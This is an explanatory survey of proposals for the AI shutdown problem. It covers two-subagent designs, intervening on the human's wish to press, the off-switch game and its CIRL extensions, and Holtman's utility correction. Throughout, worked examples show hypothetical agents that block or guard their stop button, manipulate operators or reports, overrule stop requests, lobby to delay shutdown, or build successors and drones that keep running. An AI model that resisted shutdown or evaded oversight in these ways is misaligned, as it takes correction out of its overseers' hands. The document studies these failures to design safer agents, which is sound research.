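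First, the agent responds to the button. Suppose that in the last step, working is worth 10 to the first subagent and 0 to the second, and stopping is worth the reverse. They can agree to work if the button is up and stop if it is down. The first subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, and the second as if it will certainly go down, so both value this contract at 10. Neither could do better, so each gives up all its influence over what happens in the case it rules out.

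Their second claim is that the agent keeps the option of shutting down, because its first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Let the default be worth 0 to each. Building a successor that ignores the button might be worth 12 to the first subagent and −5 to the second, which would veto it. A successor that stops after a press might be worth 11 and 2, and both would accept it. (Commenters dispute whether an earlier design by Holtman already achieved this.)

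The third claim is that the agent won't manipulate the button, since neither subagent plans as if anything could affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in this claim. Outsiders with an accurate model of the button might offer the agent bets that give it a reason to interfere with the button.

Two subagents are enough only if the button can be pressed at just one time. One commenter imagines them building a successor that checks the button once and then pursues u1 or u2 forever. Both subagents would agree to this, and the successor would ignore every later press. For longer runs, the proposal adds a subagent for each time the first press could come, and one for no press. The subagent for step 5 plans as if the button stays up for four steps and then goes down, so it would veto that successor.

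With 100 possible press times there are 101 subagents. If each independently vetoed a good plan 1% of the time, at least one would block it about 64% of the time. A commenter raised this problem for richer instructions, where the number of subagents grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no instructions would require 1,024 subagents. The problem is probably less serious for press times, because subagents for neighbouring times want nearly the same things and would tend to veto the same plans.

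### The default action and the bargain

Doing nothing is the obvious choice for the default action, which should do little harm. But the second subagent will veto every plan if it prefers none of them to doing nothing. The designer therefore needs a shutdown utility that makes some useful first action better than doing nothing, even though the subagent expects a shutdown immediately afterwards.

The veto also does not determine how the subagents divide what they gain. Suppose the default is worth 0 to each, one plan is worth 10 to the first and 1 to the second, and another is worth 4 to both. Both subagents prefer either plan to the default, so neither plan would be vetoed in favor of the default. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the first subagent, so that people can see how the agent behaves when it mostly pursues its task. A commenter objects that a subagent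 with a real veto can threaten to use it, whatever power the designer intended it to have. The second subagent could hold out for the plan worth 4 to both. Another commenter points out that each subagent would like to destroy the other before the button's state is known, which would remove the other's veto.

Wentworth and Lorell also concede that their agent has no reason to keep the button working or its operators alive. The agent might kill the operators as a side effect of its work without losing any utility. This follows from intervening on the button, because the operators come before it in the causal chain.

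### Bets, an investment and a lottery

Like the agent in Taylor's die design, this one accepts bad bets. It will bet that the button moves independently of people's attempts to press it, and lose to anyone who knows that those attempts affect the button. One commenter suggests adding a third subagent that uses the unaltered model of the world and only tries to make money on the agent's internal betting markets. Its trades would correct the agent's probabilities, but they might also restore a motive for influencing the button, a question the commenter leaves open.

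A second objection is that the veto rules out investment. Suppose the default gives a utility of 0 at every step, and investing gives (−1, 10, 10, …). The second subagent plans as if a press will come after the first step, so it compares −1 followed by shutdown with 0 followed by shutdown and vetoes the investment. If the real chance of that press is 1%, and the agent otherwise runs for ten more steps, the veto lowers expected utility by 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98.

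The reply is that these numbers are values of u1, while the second subagent cares about u2, which may value the two options quite differently. That answers the example as stated. If u2 measures only whether the agent stops, investing does not lower the second subagent's utility. But a useful u2 would also penalise leaving machinery in a dangerous state, and investments often involve half-finished work. The subagents might still agree if the plan included something the second one valued, such as a safer way to stop the machinery.

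A third objection concerns a lottery that somebody else has entered on the agent's behalf. If the agent wins, it gets many paperclips and control of its button. A commenter gives three equally likely cases:

- the button goes down, and u1 = u2 = 0;
- the button stays up, and u1 = u2 = 0;
- the agent wins control of the button, and u1 = 6 and u2 = −6.

The subagents have to agree on what to do with the button in the third case.

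| If the agent wins | E[u1 \| unpressed] | E[u2 \| pressed] | E[u1 \| do(unpressed)] | E[u2 \| do(pressed)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It presses the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| It leaves the button up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With conditioning, leaving the button up moves the winning case into the first subagent's average and out of the second's. Each gains 3, so they agree to keep the button up. With intervention, each subagent averages over all three cases whatever the agent does with the button, so neither gains anything. The lottery argument therefore works only with conditioning, which the commenter accepted when the reply pointed it out. Because the proposal uses intervention, the argument fails against it. However, two indifferent subagents would still manipulate the button for any small side benefit.

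*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a related manipulation by an agent with preferential gaps, which refuses to change the overall chance of a press. Suppose half of all days are wet, and presses come on those days. The agent works equally well in any weather but prefers being shut down on a dry day. It could arrange for the presses to come on dry days instead, which would give it shutdowns it prefers while keeping the chance of a press at one half. Intervention removes this incentive too, since the second subagent counts every day, wet or dry, as a day with a press.

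### Setting the wish

In *Stop button*, tailcalled (2021) moves the intervention to the human. The agent maximises the sum of two terms:

- the value of "the button goes down and the agent stops", if a human tries to press;
- the ordinary utility V, if no human tries.

The first term counts only if the agent stops soon after the press, for example within a minute. V can be whatever goal the designers would otherwise have given the agent, even an unsafe one.

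The agent doesn't prevent people from pressing the button, because that would lower the first term and gain nothing in the second, where nobody tries to press it. It doesn't press the button without cause, because that would lower the second term. It also has no reason to change what people want, since both terms fix what they want in advance.

The definition refers to trying to press the button, but tailcalled later identifies the variable to set as the human's wish to press it. If the designer set the attempt, the agent would keep the button working but would have no reason to leave people free to try to press it, and could keep them locked in another building. If the designer sets the wish, the agent must leave people a way to act on it.

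Setting a wish also requires more of the agent's model than setting a button, because the designer has to find the wish in the model. tailcalled suggests separate models of physics and of people, connected only through people's bodies, so that the designer can replace the person without changing anything else. The replacement must try to press the button in the various ways real people would, or the agent might learn to permit only one unusual way of stopping it.

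### A robot that blocks its own button

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 if it stores crates in front of its stop button and 9 if it leaves the way clear. It earns 9.5 if it blocks the button but installs a camera, so that it can press the button itself when it sees that someone wants to. The camera detects this wish 98% of the time. In the first design, an orderly stop after a press is worth 2 to the second subagent under every plan, and the default is worth 0 to both subagents. In the second design, a successful stop is worth 5.

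| Plan | Button set: first subagent | Button set: second subagent | Wish set: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates | 10 | 2 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Clear way | 9 | 2 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Crates and camera | 9.5 | 2 | 4.9 + 9.5 = 14.4 |

If the designer sets the button, the first subagent prefers the crates and the second has no objection, because the intervention pushes the button down even when nobody can reach it. When an operator then tries to stop the robot, the button stays up and the robot keeps going. The robot would have stopped after any press, but P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0, so it isn't obedient.

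The agent might even guard the button from people. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, the commenter who raised the lottery imagines the button in a vault surrounded by sensors. The subagents have bet everything on the button's state, so they want to read it accurately, and people might cut a wire or stand in front of the camera. Another commenter anticipates the reply that the designer could set the signal that reaches the agent, rather than the button itself, and argues that this would fail too. The agent would be certain that the signal would come, so when copying itself it might leave out the part that transmits the signal, and the button would then have no effect on the copies.

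If the designer sets the wish, blocking the button makes the robot lose the value of a successful stop, so it ranks plain crates last. But it prefers crates with a camera to a clear path. Tailcalled lists this as one of the drawbacks. A person might trip on the way to the button, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely and press it for them, which tailcalled finds inelegant but not terrible. It seems worse than that when the camera replaces the button, because the operators would then depend on the robot's judgement of what they want, and a stop button is meant to work even when that judgement is bad.

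The result also depends on how much a stop is worth. If it were worth only 0.4, the totals would be 10, 9.4 and about 9.9, and the robot would store the crates there without a camera.

Time can have the same effect. tailcalled's agent acts as if there were an even chance that it should stop, and treats people's wishes as evidence about this. Suppose that if it should stop, someone will want to press the button on the first day with probability 0.9. If nobody does, the stop cases count for only a tenth as much as before. The totals become 10 for crates, 9.5 for a clear way and 9.99 for crates with a camera, so the robot blocks the button on the second day. A commenter predicted that the agent would destroy the button once it was confident that nobody wanted to use it. In reply, tailcalled suggests choosing every action to prepare for both cases, whatever the agent has observed, but expects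 that this might cause other problems.

### What the stop leaves running

The first term rewards only the agent's own shutdown. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, people stop an agent that is turning the world into paperclips, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. Both terms are still high. In the notation of the shutdown event, S is 1 because the drones are still running, yet the agent gets full credit for stopping.

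The agent even has a small incentive to create such drones. If there is a 2% chance that a falling box will hit the button, and the task is worth 10, the second term loses 0.2. A separate machine that continues the task after the button is pressed would recover that 0.2. tailcalled suggests adding a measure of the agent's impact after a press but does not develop the idea.

The design also gives the agent a reason to keep people alive, because only living people can press the button, but no reason to make their lives worth living. The designer must also decide whose wish counts. If any one person's wish is enough to shut the agent down, it can run only with everyone's consent. If only people nearby count, the designer must specify what happens when nobody is nearby.

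### Monday and Tuesday

A commenter asked how the agent could ignore its influence on people's wishes and still respect those wishes. On Monday, the agent expects less utility from its task than the 1 it would get for being stopped. It could frighten people into pressing the button, but the commenter takes the proposal to mean that it won't, because only wishes set from outside count. On Tuesday, the agent prepares to kill everyone, and people want to stop it. By the same reasoning, it could lock the doors to the button, since its own behaviour caused their wish.

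tailcalled's answer is that the agent scores whole policies, including what it would do in response to any later wish. Let a stop be worth 1, as in the commenter's example. Suppose the task is worth 0.5 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and frightening people costs 0.1.

| Day | Policy | If someone wants to press | If nobody does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Carry on, allow a stop | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
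| Monday | Frighten people, allow a stop | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Tuesday | Leave the doors open | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Tuesday | Lock the doors if people object | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Frightening people doesn't help the agent, because someone already wants to press the button in the first case and nobody can want to in the second. Locking the doors doesn't help either, however valuable the task is, because the agent would do it only in the case where the task doesn't count.

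The agent could still lock the doors if it could tell whether a wish had been set from outside or caused by its own behaviour. To prevent this, tailcalled would train it on simulated runs in which the wish appears at various times, sometimes just after the agent has done something alarming. If people already want to press the button, setting their wish changes nothing, so the agent sees the same thing either way.

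The commenter then suggested that the agent might frighten people to find out which case it was in. This would work if people sometimes reacted naturally before the intervention took hold, which the original post seemed to allow. tailcalled corrected the description, explaining that one set of runs keeps the wish absent throughout and the other introduces it at some point regardless of what the agent does, so the agent learns nothing by frightening anyone. The commenter accepted that an agent which assumed this would see no benefit in manipulating people about the button, but doubted that training could make a capable agent assume it.

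### What each agent gets wrong

In the real world, people react to what an agent does. The commenter argues that a capable agent would notice this after training, conclude that neither of its two cases applied, and stop behaving as it had in the simulations. tailcalled replies that the agent would shut down soon after the first objection, before it had seen much evidence of its influence. This reply helps if the agent knows people only from the simulations, but an agent that had also learned about people from other data would already expect them to object to alarming behaviour. tailcalled also considers this possibility and thinks training might teach the agent to make an exception for its own button, but is less sure of that after the exchange.

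Even an agent that understood people perfectly would choose as if they didn't react, because the objective scores its policies that way. tailcalled gives the example of someone offering the agent $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and doesn't get shut down. In the case where the task counts, nobody wants to stop the agent, so it expects to get the money and does the unsafe thing. If the designer intervened on the button instead, the agent would know that people might object, but it would be wrong about whether their objections affect the button.

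The commenter compares the second design with a similar one already known at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In that design, the agent starts acting as if it should shut down when the button goes down, but doesn't treat this as evidence that it should. Unlike that agent, tailcalled's has a reason to keep the button, but its belief is further from the truth and easier to overturn. The false belief is also likely to come up more often, because most useful work among people requires predicting how they will react.

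Intervening on the wish to press the button, like causal indifference, gives the agent no reason to report a fault that its operators can't see. To give it one, the designer would have to intervene further up the causal chain, on the human's preferences. tailcalled sketches an objective in which the designer draws these preferences at random from some distribution, and the agent scores well only if it satisfies the preferences drawn. An agent that knew of a fault would then have a reason to report it or to stop by itself. But it would have to work out the preferences from people's behaviour. tailcalled doubts that this is possible and prefers to intervene on something as simple as whether a person tries to press a button.

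## What changes when the request is evidence about hidden preferences?

In the off-switch game, the agent aims to maximize the human's utility but does not know what that utility is, so a request to stop is evidence about its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working, as long as the human does not make too many mistakes. The game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a payoff that only the human knows.

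### Why an uncertain agent waits

The robot is considering an action with utility U for the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- wait, which means announcing the action and letting the human choose between U and 0.

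A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U], and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1).

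Suppose the chatbot from earlier cares only about its user's good, with the same payoffs of 1 and −1 for continuing, and is 80% sure that this user values the conversation. Then

- carrying on is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6;
- stopping is worth 0;
- asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Asking gains 0.2 because it spares the users who want to leave. A chatbot that was 99% sure would still ask but would gain only 0.01.

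The gain from asking depends on how the human's answer relates to U. If the user answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 0.3, half of 0.6, and the chatbot would do better to carry on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an answer to a lightning strike, which can also switch a robot off but carries no information about what anyone wants.

### How much human error the agent tolerates

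Now let the user give the wrong answer with probability ε. Asking is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × ε = 0.8 − ε,

so the chatbot stops asking once ε exceeds 0.2. If it is sure to degree p that the user values the conversation, asking is worth p − ε and carrying on is worth 2p − 1. For p above one half, the chatbot asks only if ε < 1 − p. In other words, the user must be less likely to answer wrongly than the chatbot is to be wrong about the user. At 99% confidence, an error rate of just over 1% is enough for the chatbot to stop asking.

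Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

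This is Theorem 2. A correction is an answer that goes against what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are related to U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which approval rises with U. The second term is what the robot would lose from corrections if they were unrelated to U. If the human answers at random, π′ is zero and Δ is −|μ|/2. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

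Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain always asks and is too inefficient to be useful.

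The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### An answer the agent would ignore

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little error it takes. An assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. He believes that the booking's utility is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

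0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2%. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting to gathering free information, which never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Neth points out that waiting also removes Rob's option to book after Alice says "no". When the error rate ε is 2%, doing as Alice says is worth 39.68. Listening and then deciding for himself is worth 40, the same as not asking, because he would book whatever she said. Deferring to Alice and booking without asking lead to different outcomes only when she says "no", so Rob stops deferring at exactly the error rate where he would start overruling a refusal if he could.

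Some agents might not want the information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and so may an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. An agent may also avoid evidence because it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks a capable agent should have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems can malfunction. These cases limit how widely the theorem applies, but misleading answers are a more serious problem because they affect even the ideal reasoners for which the theorem was proved.

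Neth agrees that Rob is rational not to defer to an answer he distrusts, and that his decision looks acceptable if his prior (his initial probabilities) is reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right utility function, and the right prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob were confident enough in the plan, he would carry it out without asking.

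### A sign error

The agent can also be wrong about how its actions affect the human's utility. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey considers an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 10% probability, the programmers have made a sign error and the agent scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

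The faulty agent assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the expected total would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding an off switch does not help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent is certain that continuing is better, so it treats a request to stop as a human error. Theorem 1 assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about U, which this agent does not.

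Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on request. The human can order the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky path anyway, order a shutdown. This yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The solution fails if the agent can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The agent should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it.

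Another safeguard has the agent obey for a trial period, then check how well its model predicted the human's choices, and defer permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey describes an agent that would pass this check and still be dangerous. It cannot tell a good action from a bad one, records both as the same action, and always performs the bad one. During the trial the human always chooses the good action, so the agent's predictions seem perfect. If the good action were shutting down, the agent would ignore every shutdown request after the trial.

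### Distorting a report and decoding it

In Example 26 of Carey and Everitt, the agent may be wrong about how people respond to manipulation. A human wants option 0 (shutdown), 1 or 2 with equal probability and tells the agent which. Manipulation shifts the report by one, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. An agent that knows this can manipulate the human, shift the report back and provide the option the human wants.

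The expected utilities that Carey and Everitt give are consistent with utilities of 1 for the right service, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for shutdown, plus a small bonus for manipulating.

| Policy | Agent's model of the human is right | Agent's model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, do as asked | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulate, then decode | Slightly above 2/3 | −2/3 |

The obedient agent earns 1 from two of the three kinds of human and 0 from the one who wants it to shut down. Now suppose manipulation really shifts reports by two. An agent that decodes a shift of one always picks the wrong option. It provides the wrong service to two kinds of human and shuts down needlessly for the third, for an average of −2/3. (The text of the example describes the second kind of human as immune to manipulation, but the figure's caption and the agent's best response fit a shift of two.)

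Carey and Everitt write that the agent picks whichever decoder suits the model it finds more likely, but with a small bonus it would have to be much surer than that. If the bonus is 0.1, manipulating is better than obeying only when the agent is more than 92.5% sure of its model. This is another case where a confident agent does not obey, and here it also spoils the evidence that could have corrected it.

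Carey and Everitt also prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever it should, asked or not, under four conditions (Proposition 18):

1. It can work out the human's preferences with certainty from what it observes.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from those preferences, it observes everything that the human knows when deciding whether to ask.

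Such an agent knows at least as much as the human by the time it decides. The request may have contributed to that knowledge, but the agent would stop for the right users even if it had learned their preferences another way. In Example 26, the agent is unsure how manipulation affects people, so it can no longer be certain of their preferences after manipulating them, and the first condition fails.

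### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a human and an AI assistant each observe part of the situation and have private information. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides. They share a payoff, and Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

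In one example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

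If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, since legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 and modern code 5/4. The assistant shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational, yet in half the cases the human has no chance to stop it. If H=0 means that the human would refuse, then P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1/2.

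Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without lowering the payoff if its observations add nothing to the human's (Proposition 4.3). The assistant never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own. Full communication from either side has the same effect. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the human could tell the assistant the version, the assistant could achieve the same average by itself.

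Between these extremes, better information can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the pair does best when the assistant always waits and the human approves only 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and wait only on type B. The human then knows that any code awaiting approval is type B and approves it on 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average to 4/3. If the assistant always waited, the human would not know the type, and the average would be only 7/6.

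The assistant may also wait less often if it has less information, if it can send more messages, or if the human can send fewer. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a designer cannot assume that it will make the assistant wait more often.

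That result about payoffs requires the human to understand the assistant's policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's waiting. Extra information can then lower the payoff, so an assistant that shares the human's goals may have a reason to keep the human less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise the human's payoff could still do something people would object to, because a payoff function may not capture everything they care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

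### Making deference a goal of its own

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards waiting directly, whether or not the human's answer is informative. It adds messages from the assistant to the game of Garber and colleagues and gives the assistant five utilities:

- **Deference (U1)** is 1 if it waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
- **Switch access (U2)** is 0 if its move leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
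- **Truthfulness (U3)** is 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact (U4)** is 0 if it leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, and otherwise falls to as low as −1.
- **Task (U5)** is the ordinary payoff, which lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum with weights α1 > α2 > α3 > α4 > α5 > 0. The weights must also satisfy

- α1 > α3 + α4/2 + Bα5;
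- α3 > α4/2 + Bα5;
- α4 > 2Bα5/c, where c is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty.

Suppose B is 1, c is 0.5 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the assistant waits and everything else goes as badly as possible, it scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it acts without approval and everything else goes as well as possible, it scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting is therefore always better, however confident the assistant is and however often the human makes mistakes. The other two inequalities give the same result for telling the truth and for avoiding side effects.

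By Theorem 1 of the paper, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, has minimal impact and otherwise pursues the task. In Carey's example, the agent would now wait despite a sign error in the task utility, because that utility is too small to outweigh deference.

Nayebi proves that the agent gives the human a choice, but assumes that a refusal takes effect. The rules of the game guarantee that the agent stops if it waits and the human refuses. The agent may also say nothing, or choose whichever true statement best serves its task utility. If developers rewarded it for keeping machines running, it could stay silent about a fault unless the low-impact term happened to penalise this.

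In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate the five utilities. Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. With the weights above, this probability is at most 3.2 times the sum of the planning error and four times the estimation error. If each error is 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05 = 16%. This requires the estimation error to be at most 0.01 in every possible situation, and a sign error in the deference utility would make the estimation error 20.

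### Corrigible but harmful, helpful but not corrigible

An agent that always waits for approval can still be bad for people. In Nayebi's Proposition 2, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. The corrigible agent waits, gets approval and acts, producing −2. In a second case, acting is worth a small positive amount and shutting down is worth 0. An agent that acts without asking benefits the human but isn't corrigible. Corrigibility and net benefit are therefore logically independent.

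Shutdown instructability rules out a net loss, but the first case fails two of its conditions. The careless human isn't vigilant, and the agent isn't cautious because shutting down brings a loss of 1. Nayebi restores the guarantee by assuming vigilance and caution (Proposition 3).

An instructable policy must ensure that the human is vigilant. Nayebi's agent must not lie, but his approach assumes that the human will then refuse when they should. Designers can therefore specify the first four utilities without knowing what the human wants, which they could not do for a vigilance constraint. But they must ensure by other means that the human is paying attention and knows enough to judge.

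### A request that the agent may overrule

Suppose a chatbot is 99% sure that its user values the conversation, and users answer wrongly 2% of the time. The user asks to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user values the conversation falls to

(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.67.

Carrying on is still worth about 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34, so a chatbot that treats the request only as evidence carries on. If it learned that someone else had set the request from outside, as the experimenters did in ShutdownMod, the request would not be evidence about the user. The probability would go back to 0.99, and the chatbot would have even less reason to stop.

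Obedience requires the chatbot to stop in both cases, since P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1 must hold regardless of why the user made the request. Causal indifference gives the chatbot a reason to stop by scoring its plan with the request set to "stop". If 99% of users value the conversation, as the chatbot believes, obeying a request to stop leaves users worse off by 0.34 on average, because most such requests are mistakes. But if only half of users value it, 98% of those who ask to stop really want to leave, and overruling them leaves them worse off by 0.96 on average. Without obedience or causal indifference, the chatbot would still overrule them, because it acts on its 99% estimate.

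## Do the results hold over many steps and for successor agents?

A model with a single request leaves out much of what an agent could do about shutdown. People may press the button at step 5, at step 500 or never. If the agent builds a factory at step 3, the factory keeps running after people press the button at step 6. The agent may also hand its work to a second agent, which might not stop when the first one does.

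### An indifferent agent builds a machine

Suppose an agent has to build a machine that will make ten cars in each of two steps. Once the machine is running, the agent can affect production only by sending it commands. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. Between the two steps, people may press a button to say that they no longer want petrol cars, after which a petrol car is worth −2. One available machine makes petrol cars whether or not the button is pressed. Another monitors the button and switches to electric cars if it is pressed.

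Under utility indifference, the agent scores each machine by what it would produce if nobody pressed the button. Each would produce 20 petrol cars, worth 40, so the agent has no preference between the machines. If the button sensor cost as much as one petrol car, the agent would build the machine without it. After a press, the agent itself would do everything it could to obey, but the machine would keep making petrol cars and S would still be 1.

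Causal indifference avoids this because it also scores each machine with the button pressed. The first machine then scores −20 in the second step, and the other scores 10. But causal indifference does this for only one request at one time, so a successor that ignored shutdown requests after that time would score just as well. This is why the two-subagent proposal needs extra subagents for longer runs.

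### A correction that works at any step

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, extends utility indifference to a Markov decision process in which the press can come at any step. The state has two parts: r, the agent's reward function, and x, the rest of the world. With r inside the state, the model can represent an agent that rewrites its own goal or loses it to an attacker. Write V(r, x) for the discounted reward, measured by r, that an agent with reward function r can expect from x onwards. At each step the agent receives

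- R_N if nobody has pressed the button;
- R_S + f(x) if somebody has just pressed it;
- R_S if somebody pressed it earlier,

where f(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x).

As in utility indifference, this cancels the effect of the press on the agent's expected total.

Holtman's payment, unlike that of Soares and colleagues, depends on the state of the world when the button is pressed, so the agent has no reason to build a device that presses the button when things go badly. Holtman simulated both payments. The agent could make 10 cars as usual, or gamble on making 20 or none, with a small arm that pressed the button if it lost. With the older payment, it gambled at every probability of winning he tried, down to 0.3. With Holtman's, it gambled only when the probability of winning was above 0.5, and was indifferent at exactly 0.5.

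The simulated world is a car factory with the same car values as above. In each of 25 steps, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it at the end of step 6. Without the correction, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever lobbying had any effect, and once a single lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps, the button was never pressed. With the correction, the agent never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars after the press.

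The drawback of this indifference is that the agent ignores what it knows about the press. In one run, it knew that the press would come at the end of the current step, but it still spent that step improving a petrol line that it would never use.

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like an R_N agent before a press and exactly like an R_S agent after it, given three constraints. (In the full design, R_N includes a penalty, described below.)

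The first constraint is that the agent can always keep its reward function without losing anything. A bribe can break this. When a visitor in the simulation offered extra petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, the agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With an added penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent required about 5,006 cars.

The other two constraints require that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function is inside the agent. If the physics does depend on it, the agent can gain by building a device that detects an agent whose reward function is R_S and sabotages that agent's electric cars. The device never goes off, because the real agent's reward function is the combined one. But it lowers V(R_S, x), which the correction subtracts, so it raises the agent's total. The agent then lobbies for an early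 button press to collect the gain. A revised correction prevents this by calculating both values with the agent's actual reward function left in the world.

### Would it build a successor that ignores the button?

Wentworth, who proposed the design with two subagents, argues that before the button is pressed, this agent plans as if it will maximise R_N forever, so it will prefer successors that do the same. A commenter replied that the simulation shows otherwise.

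In that simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent sends it a signal, and the other cannot be stopped. Both cost the same. With the correction alone, the agent was indifferent between them. Holtman then added a penalty that subtracts 10,000 from R_N in any state from which an R_S agent could expect less than 5. With the penalty, the agent always built the version that could be stopped.

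Wentworth suggested a simpler test, in which the agent only chooses between a machine that ignores the button and one that responds to it. We can settle this with the two-step factory if we add a third machine, which switches to electric cars when the agent tells it to. We assume that the chance of a press is 1/2 and that there is no discounting.

| Machine | Utility indifference | Holtman's correction | With the penalty | Second step after a press, by R_S |
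|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 40 | 40 | −19,960 | −20 |
| Obeys the agent | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Watches the button | 40 | 35 | −14,965 | 10 |

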